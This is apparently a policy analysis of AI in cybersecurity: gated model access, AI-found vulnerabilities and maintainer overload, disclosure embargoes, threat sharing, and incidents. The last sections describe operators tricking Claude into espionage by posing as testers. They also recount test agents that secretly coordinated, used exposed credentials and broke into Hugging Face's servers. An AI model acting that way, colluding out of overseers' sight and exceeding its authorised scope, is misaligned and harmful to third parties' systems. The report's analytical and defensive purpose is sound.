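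Red Team Access also allows authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, evidence of recent work and two testers with offensive security certificates. Reviews are meant to take two weeks, but high demand has slowed them. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. The US government helps to review each application, and these reviews have no target time.

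All three tiers forbid some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Anthropic also makes organisations replace, at least every seven days, the keys that let their software reach the model. From 15 December, Defense Access will stop accepting static or long-lived keys, because someone who stole a key could use the model without passing the identity check.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for common defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing and vulnerability research. Anthropic lets approved individuals use its strongest Mythos models but limits what they can do with them, whereas OpenAI also limits which models they get. Under OpenAI's rules in late November, an individual with Blue got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Reduced refusals on Astra required Red, which individuals couldn't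 apply for.

Users need another approval on top of Red to use GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests something risky. OpenAI also trained it on a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in to teach it which systems it may touch. This addresses a danger that identity checks can't remove, since an honest tester can still start an agent that enters somebody else's network without permission. An access scheme for powerful agents therefore needs cybersecurity's rules about permission and scope as well as AI safety's tests of how the agent behaves.

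### The access OpenAI withdrew in August

Around 19 August 2026, some Daybreak Blue users found that it had disappeared from their accounts. At least three described the problem in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One had used the programme for more than a month and lost access without warning. Support blamed a technical issue affecting a limited number of users and told this person to reapply. The user did so and was found ineligible, and support said it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Another user exchanged more than 20 messages with AI support without learning why access had been lost.

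OpenAI confirmed on its help page that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. "This was our error," it wrote, and it apologised for the disruption. Users could reapply under the current requirements, but OpenAI did not guarantee that they would regain access. It also wrote that verification did not support retries or appeals.

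The wording suggests that the fault let through some people who should have failed the check. If so, OpenAI had a good reason to check them again, but it did not explain what the fault was or how many accounts it affected. Neither the users nor OpenAI suggested that the company had singled out researchers because of their work.

By late November OpenAI had slightly relaxed its rules, allowing another attempt at verification if the verification page offered one. Support staff still couldn't overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. An approved defender could still lose a tool in the middle of an incident and have nobody to ask for a review.

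### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of gating

All these schemes depend on the developer controlling the model. But in October the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

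The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But a model that scores 81% is still good at hacking, and its predecessor's score suggests that the rest of its training added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed. This isn't surprising, because learning how software works involves learning a good deal about how it breaks.

Filtering training data still has one advantage over training a model to refuse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing and then use the knowledge it already has. If filtering kept that knowledge out, they have to find suitable material and train the model on it. That takes more effort, but much of the material is public, and a well-funded group could probably do it.

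The model's size is another temporary obstacle for attackers. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even with each parameter compressed to half a byte, it would take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. But attackers can rent the hardware, and nobody can recall the weights now that they are public. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, warns that increasingly capable open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

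Gating can then withhold only what the best closed models do better than the open ones. Anthropic's categories already allow for this, because finding a vulnerability counts as high-risk only if other widely available models would struggle to find it. When a strong open model is released, developers should therefore test which blocked tasks it can do and consider unblocking those for defenders. They should also compare reliability and cost, because an open model that succeeds once in 50 expensive attempts hasn't made a task widely available.

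Closed models may also help open ones catch up. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the earlier Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice known as distillation. If he is right, limits on access have to guard against customers who copy a model's skills as well as those who use them in attacks.

### A head start, but for whom?

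The case for gating is that defenders can use the time before attackers catch up. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) calls this period the "defender's window". In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. That is enough time to find and fix many vulnerabilities if the right people have access.

Critics complain that the defenders who get access are large firms in rich countries. The rules partly support this complaint. A large company may already have the security certificates that speed up an application for Red Team Access, while a small utility may have one person looking after all its computers. Anthropic's free plan doesn't qualify for any tier, and OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. Daybreak isn't available in every region. In September OpenAI offered access to Ukraine's government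 to help protect civilian infrastructure, but deals with one government at a time will leave most countries waiting for access.

OpenAI also supplies its models through security companies and consultancies such as Accenture, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the partner keeps control of the model and the customer gets the partner's help. This makes misuse less likely and suits customers without security staff, but small organisations still have to find and pay for a partner.

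How unfair this is depends on the software. If a browser company uses a restricted model to find and fix a vulnerability, users in poor countries who install the patch benefit as much as anyone. Giving early access to the maintainers of widely used software can therefore help people who never see the model. But it does nothing for a town whose water pumps run on a program that a local contractor wrote 15 years ago. Nobody else will check that program, so the town needs either its own access or someone to use the model on its behalf.

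Waiting for access harms even organisations that eventually get it. When OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group, it conceded that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). Briefly restricting access still seems justified for abilities that open models lack, because an early release would help attackers immediately and many defenders are slow to act. The case for restriction gets weaker every month, and it hardly applies to tasks that an open model already does well.

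### What a fair scheme needs

Applicants need to know in advance what evidence will count. Anthropic's list of the evidence it accepts for Red Team Access is a good example to follow, though Anthropic warns that meeting the list doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI considers factors such as an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which a volunteer would find hard to demonstrate or dispute.

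Quick decisions on applications matter because defenders' head start is so short. A two-week wait uses up more than a tenth of a four-month lead. Anthropic reduces the effect of delay by giving applicants for a higher tier access to the lower tier while they wait, if they qualify for it. Other schemes could do the same, and could review applications from organisations under active attack first.

Rejected applicants should be able to appeal to a person who didn't make the first decision. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, which helps if they have better evidence but not if the reviewer made a mistake. Developers have some reason to keep the details of their checks secret from forgers, but they could still tell applicants whether the problem was their identity, evidence, region or intended use. Users should also get a warning before they lose access, unless there are signs of misuse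 or a stolen account.

If a developer filters defenders' requests less strictly, it has to log them so that it can catch afterwards some of what it no longer blocks. But these logs can contain unfixed vulnerabilities and clients' code, which makes them a target for theft. Defenders also worry about how the developer will use the logs. In late October OpenAI told individual Blue users that it would use their data to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. OpenAI later told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. A fair scheme would put that limit in its terms from the start, and would state how long the developer keeps the logs and who can read them.

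Small organisations need reserved places in access programmes and people who can help them. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, giving priority to groups such as water utilities, local governments and open-source maintainers. Hoodline (2026) reports that Anthropic is offering up to $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller governments. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the company has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers.

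Credits are of little use to a utility that has nobody to run the model or check its findings. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat intelligence among US public bodies, addresses this by combining access with training and hands-on help. An organisation like MS-ISAC could also apply once and vouch for its members, so that each small town doesn't have to apply separately. Volunteer maintainers may have no organisation to vouch for them, but years of public work on a project are good evidence of who they are and why they need the model.

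## Turning AI-found software bugs into installed fixes

A defender with a powerful model can find hundreds of suspected bugs in a week. Finding them doesn't protect users until someone has checked the bugs, fixed them and got the fixes onto users' machines. AI has sped up those steps much less than it has sped up finding bugs. The problem is worst in open-source software, where the person who has to write the fix is often a volunteer.

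### From candidate to installed patch

The process begins when a person or a model flags a possible fault in some piece of code, called a candidate. Under the usual steps of coordinated disclosure, somebody then reproduces the fault, rates its severity and reports it to the maintainer, who releases a fix for users to install.

The time each step takes is easiest to see at curl, a free tool for transferring data. It runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to AISLE (2026), a company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities. curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, described the project's routine in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). A team of seven experienced maintainers usually sends a first reply to a vulnerability report within an hour. They then take between hours and several days to check whether the report is right, and most reports don't describe a security problem. If the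 problem is real, they agree with the reporter on its severity and draft a patch.

Writing the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Users still have to wait for the next release. In October, curl brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw, and that release also fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026).

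Installation is often the slowest step. Many people use curl without knowing it, inside a car or a phone app, and depend on that product's maker to pass on the update. Even vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's research reported by Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

### Project Glasswing's first results

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Cloudflare, Cisco and Oracle. These partners searched their own code for bugs. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and hired six security firms to check the results.

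Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. One of the vulnerabilities found in open-source software was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and run a fake bank site that looked genuine.

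The table gives Anthropic's counts for open-source projects. The May totals for reports and patches of all severities come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

| Stage | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
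| Assessed by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Reviewers judged 90.6% of the model's 1,752 findings to be real bugs, but rated only 62.4% as high or critical severity. Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 serious bugs reported to them.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days that its policy allows before it publishes a bug's details. Some had probably fixed bugs without announcing it. Many were already overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

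But the maintainers caused only part of the delay. In May, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. By November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings of all severities, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reviewed reports. Some of the other confirmed findings were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many of the rest.

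Companies fixed their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this is because these companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Firefox is open source too, so the important difference is probably that Mozilla has paid staff who can change the code themselves. The 2,100 patches aren't directly comparable with the 75, because they cover all severities and the weaker model may have found easier bugs.

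The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and found it strange that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch. He also objected that Anthropic released too little detail for anyone to check its claims, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about secrecy with a public ledger. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short string computed from the full description that changes if anyone alters a word. When it later publishes the description, outsiders can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic didn't invent or rewrite the finding in the meantime, but the hash doesn't show whether the bug mattered.

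### The dispute over the counts

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the ledger since it opened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 findings with the 217 that the ledger marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Garrity calls this "a staggering failure".

Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date, up from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By this count, maintainers fixed 208 bugs in the period when the ledger showed 15. Late updates to the ledger probably explain much of the gap. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and reveals which project a bug was in only when the disclosure window closes, which can be about 45 days after a patch.

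Both totals are too low because developers fix some bugs without announcing it. Garrity's own search of public records found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, about twice the 217 fixes in the ledger. Published CVE entries usually come with a patch, so the ledger's count is almost certainly too low.

Comparing fixes with all 37,966 findings is also misleading, because many are unchecked and maintainers can only fix bugs they know about. The total counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or hypothesis the model produced, before anyone has checked it. Maintainers had patched 12% of the 5,087 findings reported to them, which is still a low share but up from 6% in May.

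Garrity's argument about severity is better supported. Of the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. When Anthropic announced the project, it cited thousands of severe vulnerabilities, relying largely on the model's own ratings.

The two sides also disagree about duplicates. Under Anthropic's definitions, a ledger entry marked as a duplicate repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity instead takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the bugs first, and points out that the ledger gained more than 1,600 of them while Anthropic's claimed accuracy rose to 94.2%. That figure measures how often the model finds a real bug. It overstates how often its reports give a maintainer something new and useful, because it includes bugs that somebody had already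 reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

VulnCheck has a commercial reason to be sceptical, because it sells vulnerability intelligence that competes with some of what AI companies now offer. Anthropic has at least as strong a reason to advertise its model. Anyone can check most of these figures. They suggest that Glasswing found many real bugs, overstated how dangerous they were and got far more of them fixed than VulnCheck's headline implies.

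Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. This could mean that the bugs were of little use to attackers or that patches arrived in time, but the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

### What happened at curl

In September 2025 curl was getting three or four security reports a week. By May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that the reports were better than ever and that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg wrote that about 10 new reports a day had arrived over one October weekend and the days after it.

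The early AI-written reports were mostly invented, describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. The curl project stopped paying bug bounties on 1 February 2026 to discourage them. The reports that followed were largely accurate, which in some ways made the maintainers' work harder, since a good report takes longer to assess than an obvious fake.

Some people tell Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that real vulnerabilities leave users exposed no matter who or what found them. Some of curl's maintainers also sell support for it and have promised their customers secure releases.

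In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to maintainers without human review. Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl, so Stenberg thought the service could be useful. On 5 November the team received one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic's model had rated one medium severity and the rest low. Each came with a way to reproduce it, and many had a suggested patch.

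The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 (11%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. Stenberg (2026) writes that the remaining one was completely wrong, because its recommended fix would have replaced correct code in curl with code that had the vulnerability it warned about.

Anthropic's own test of the scanner had produced much better results. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that penetration testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. That test covered only findings rated high or critical, while curl's were nearly all rated low. curl is also among the most heavily audited programs in the world, so its easily found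 vulnerabilities may already have been fixed.

Another likely cause is that models are better at spotting faulty code than at judging whether an attacker could reach it. A crash is a vulnerability if a stranger's website can trigger it, but just a bug if users can only crash their own copy of the program. Which one it is depends on how people use the program, and its maintainers know that best.

Maintainers at other projects have had better experiences. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports another widely used cryptography library, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as people's and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit that an engineer could check immediately. But large projects seem to be the worst affected overall. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that their maintainers ranked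 burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey.

### How better finding can leave users less safe

A project's backlog of confirmed, unfixed vulnerabilities changes each week by the difference between what comes in and what goes out:

$$B_{t+1} - B_t = C_t - F_t$$

$B_t$ is the backlog at the start of week $t$, $C_t$ is the number of confirmed reports that arrive that week, and $F_t$ is the number of fixes completed that week. A better model raises $C_t$ at once, but $F_t$ depends on how many hours maintainers have.

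Glasswing's figures give a rough idea of how fast the backlog grew. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of human-reviewed reports rose by 1,395, from 467 to 1,862, while the number of patches rose by 532. Even if every new patch had fixed a reviewed report, the backlog would have grown by 863, or about 37 a week. Maintainers would have had to patch bugs 2.6 times as fast to keep up. The true growth would be smaller if maintainers patched some bugs silently, and larger if some unreviewed reports describe real bugs.

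The bugs were in the software before anyone reported them, so a longer list doesn't by itself make users less safe. The danger comes from what the list does to the maintainers' work. Suppose a team can handle 10 reports a week. It used to get eight, two of them serious, and it fixed both. Better models now send it 40 reports a week, four of them serious. If the team takes them in order of arrival, it gets through a quarter of them and fixes one serious vulnerability a week instead of two. The finders have become twice as good at finding serious vulnerabilities, and the users get half as many serious fixes. (The numbers are invented.)

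Accurate severity ratings would let the team handle the four serious reports first. If the model rates nearly everything as high severity, the team has to read most of the reports to find those four.

Disclosure deadlines add to the risk. If a bug is still unpatched when its embargo ends, the finder may publish the details, and attackers will learn of it before a fix exists. Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the bug and then target users who haven't updated. Anthropic warns of new risks during this period, when bugs are found quickly but patched slowly.

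A team can handle more reports if they come with tested patches. If the invented team has 80 working hours a week and spends eight on each report, perhaps four to check it and four to write and test a fix, it can handle ten a week. If each report came with a reliable test and a patch that passes it, two hours of review might be enough, and the team could handle all 40. But the time saved depends on the patch being right, and at curl one suggested repair would have made the software worse. Somebody still has to test each patch before the maintainer sees it, and that person should know the project.

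### Four ways to relieve maintainers

GitHub, which hosts most of the projects concerned, and its owner Microsoft have tried doing the checking themselves. Their pilot used a bug-finding system called Codename MDASH. Several of the system's builders were on the team that won the US military research agency's AI Cyber Challenge, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot narrowed thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports to six projects.

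The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) that a Microsoft model did the first scan and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a specific fix before contacting the maintainers. By 15 November the projects had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities and released 14 of the fixes. A maintainer of the image program ImageMagick said that reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour before repair can begin, and that the checked reports made this much more efficient.

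MDASH's fix rate was 14% when counting only fixes that maintainers had created and released, which is how Anthropic's dashboard describes Glasswing's 629 fixes. That is close to Glasswing's rate of 12%, while MDASH's 56% rate uses a broader measure. The six projects were also well known and already had support from a GitHub fund, so their maintainers may have had more time than most to fix bugs. Older evidence suggests that careful reports help. GitHub (2023) found that maintainers fixed 96% of the vulnerabilities its security team reported, usually with suggested fixes and help with testing, compared with about 80% of reports in general.

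The researchers spent about two days on manual checks for each project. Each of the 99 reports therefore took about one person-hour to check if that means two days of one person's time, or nearly seven if all seven researchers worked both days. At those rates, checking 5,000 reports would take between three and 19 person-years. The large AI companies could easily afford that, though finding enough people with the right skills may be harder.

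Paid triage is a similar remedy that doesn't depend on the company that found the bug. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation initiative for open-source security, helps maintainers process incoming reports, and Anthropic has partnered with it for this purpose. GitHub, Anthropic, AWS, Google and OpenAI have together committed $12.5 million, according to daily.dev's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. Mark Ryland of AWS, quoted by OpenSSF, says that projects need tools and expertise as well as money. Expertise is probably scarcer than tools, since curl's results show how much judging a report depends on knowing the software. Triagers who stay with the same few projects for a year should therefore be more useful than a large pool who take whatever report comes next.

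Slower reporting costs no money and respects what some maintainers have asked for, but it mostly leaves bugs waiting with the finder instead of the maintainer, still unfixed. The delay helps if the finder uses it to remove duplicates, send the worst bugs first and prepare patches. It does harm if critical vulnerabilities wait along with trivial ones, so any agreement to slow down should exempt critical vulnerabilities. OSS Scanner takes nearly the opposite approach, but Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it only for projects that already keep up with verified high and critical reports, which excludes the maintainers who most need help.

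The US government has also planned a vulnerability clearinghouse. In early December 2026 it was unclear whether the clearinghouse had begun work, so maintainers can't yet rely on it. Its most obvious use would be to merge findings from several AI companies, so that each project gets only one report per bug. In the test of OSS Scanner, 11 of 97 findings were duplicates. If that share is typical, merging would remove only about a tenth of the reports. A clearinghouse would be more useful if its staff also checked severity and sent tested patches. Some foreign maintainers may hesitate to share unfixed vulnerabilities with a government whose agencies use them for spying.

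Of the four, checked reports with patches have the best supporting evidence. Paid triage could extend the same help to projects that no AI company has chosen. The companies that scan for bugs should check their reports and prepare patches by default, because they can limit the reports they send to the number they can prepare patches for.

### Do embargoes still make sense?

An embargo is useful only while attackers don't know about the bug. In April, the open-source maintainer Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that other people could trivially discover any bug found with AI, and to stop handling such bugs in secret (Stanley, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Stanley also worried that AI services train on what users type. If so, a researcher who discusses a secret bug with a chatbot may help another user find it.

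The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn small public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit, so embargoes protect users less than they did and projects need to patch and release faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his argument.

curl has acted on its own version of this. Since late October it has handled reports of low or medium severity in public and kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to the flood of reports. In public, anyone can help to assess a report or write the advisory, and the team had rated over 90% of recent submissions below high. By mid-November more than 50 reports had come in this way, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November 2026.

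The case against embargoes depends on how often two people find the same bug. Garrity (2026) notes in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that AISLE found and fixed an OpenSSL vulnerability well before Anthropic reported it. In September, when the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed, Garrity counted 18 findings in it that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. That is about 9%, close to the 11% of duplicates in the scanner test, although the 11% may include Anthropic's own repeats.

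These figures are probably too low, because attackers don't report what they find, but they don't support the claim that everyone can find every bug. The relevant risk for an embargo is that someone else will find the bug before the embargo ends. That risk grows with each added week, just as the chance that an unreliable jailbreak works at least once grows with each try.

At 1% a week, the chance is 12% over a 13-week embargo. At 5% a week, it is 49% over 13 weeks but about 10% over two. So as models improve, it makes sense for serious bugs to try shortening embargoes before giving up on them. A two-week embargo only works if maintainers can write the patch in that time, which is another reason to send a patch with the report.

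For minor bugs, curl's policy seems right. Secrecy slows the work down, and an attacker gains little from a flaw that can do little damage. The main risk is misjudging a bug's severity, since one that looks harmless may become dangerous when combined with another. Researchers who are unsure can submit privately and get the curl team's opinion first.

### Measuring success

Three measures are more useful than the number of bugs found, which programmes like Glasswing usually advertise. The first is the share of reports that maintainers confirm as new vulnerabilities. This share was 11% for curl's scan, even though nearly all of its findings were real bugs of some kind. Programmes should publish the share for each severity level, using the maintainer's severity rating instead of the model's.

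Average time to patch can make patching look faster than it is, because it includes only bugs that have been fixed, and those tend to be the easy ones. Anthropic stated in May that high- and critical-severity bugs take two weeks to patch on average, when 455 of the 530 it had reported had no known patch. A better measure is the share of all bugs reported in a given month that had a released fix after 30 and 90 days.

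The share of users who have installed the patch matters most. After three months, a project that took a month to write a fix and got it to 90% of users has protected a larger share of its users than one that took a week and reached 30%. This share is also the hardest to measure. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't cover it, and Anthropic warns there that "patched" does not mean widely installed. Researchers can scan internet servers to see which version each one runs. But only the manufacturers may know which version of a library is in their cars and appliances, and they would have to publish the figures.

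## Sharing threat information and investigating incidents

When an attack succeeds before anyone has installed a patch, defenders need to know what earlier victims learned about the attacker. If an AI model carried out part of the attack, they also need to know what the model's developer can see of it.

### What each side can see

Suppose an intruder uses a commercial AI model to break into a shipping company. The company's security team can recover the internet addresses the intruder connected from, the malicious files left behind and the passwords used to move between machines. If the team shares these traces, known as indicators of compromise, other companies can search their own records for the same address or file. The team can also describe the intruder's methods and targets, for example that the intruder poses as a customs broker and targets firms with old booking software. Information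 about methods usually stays useful for longer, because an intruder can change an address in minutes but needs time to learn a new way in.

The developer has the customer's account and payment details, the prompts, the model's answers and a log of the tools the model used. These may show that the same customer asked about five other shipping companies, which haven't noticed anything yet. But the developer often can't tell whether a stolen password worked, or whether the customer was a tester the company had hired. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer has no logs at all.

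When an agent attacks without instructions, investigators also have to explain why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of such incidents into three groups: faults in the system, such as in its training; things the agent encountered, such as hostile instructions on a web page; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. The victim's network logs could look identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, investigators need prompts, activity logs and details of the agent's tools, which existing reporting processes mostly don't collect.

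### The law on sharing

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, distinct from the agency CISA) protects companies that share traces of attacks with the government or with one another. The protection covers antitrust law, so competitors can warn each other without risking a charge of collusion, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), companies also keep legal privilege over the information they share, and the law limits the government's use of it for regulatory enforcement. In return, companies must act for a cybersecurity purpose and remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

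CISA 2015 is especially useful to AI developers because prompts are customers' messages, and privacy laws can restrict sharing them with the government. The Act permits companies to share threat indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law". But Congress wrote it before modern chatbots existed. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the Act's definitions could cover a lot of what AI requires but would benefit from an update. A user's request for help breaking into a named company probably counts as an indicator. The Act less clearly covers an agent's reasoning or training history, which explain why a developer's own system misbehaved.

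The Act's original term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with several lapses, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over online speech. On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill with another short extension, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take the Senate in January, which may make a longer renewal easier.

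Daniel hasn't seen much change in sharing so far, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that hadn't yet started sharing. These are likely to include many AI developers and their customers.

In March 2025, the developers in the Frontier Model Forum also signed a private agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This lets one developer warn another about an attacker who has moved to its model, but it doesn't directly help organizations such as shipping companies and hospitals.

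### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of hostile human use. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using the agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks.

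Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making four to six important decisions per campaign. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Over ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

Security researchers complained that the public report gave defenders almost nothing they could use. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and detectable with existing tools.

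The complaint is fair, because a company that Anthropic hadn't contacted couldn't use the report to check whether the same people had been in its network. Outsiders couldn't test the 80–90% estimate either, because only Anthropic had the logs. But the admission that Claude invented results makes the account more believable, because it reflects badly on Anthropic's own product.

A list of addresses would have helped companies search their September records for past attacks more than it would have helped them block new ones. If a group replaces half of its addresses every week, only about 0.4% ($2^{-8}$) of those it used in mid-September would still have been active when Anthropic published eight weeks later.

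Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack after its breach in July 2026. The security company Elastic matched each stage to a detection rule that its customers could switch on. Elastic sells those rules and says they already covered this type of behaviour. Even so, a customer could use the list to see which stages its own defences would have missed.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance, after its own investigation, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

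The AI tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, the headlines about an AI-powered theft are misleading, because the attackers ran a patient, traditional operation against a company that had given an AI tool too much power.

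Segal is probably right about the preparation, since North Korean groups were using fake job interviews long before they had capable AI models. But AI may still have mattered, because the hijacked tool may have been the only way to reach the money and not just a convenience. To find out, investigators would have to check whether a stolen employee login would have let the attackers do what they told the tool to do. If so, AI made little difference.

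Binance and any outside supplier of the tool's model are the most likely to hold those records. Other exchanges need different information, such as the fake recruiters' names and the accounts that received the money. They also need to know which permissions made the tool worth hijacking, so they can remove those permissions from their own tools.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is the main case so far of hostile autonomous action. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the hacking test, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but on 8 July one began leaving messages for the others on a shared internal service, and within a few hours more than 50 had joined in.

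On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems the next day. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.
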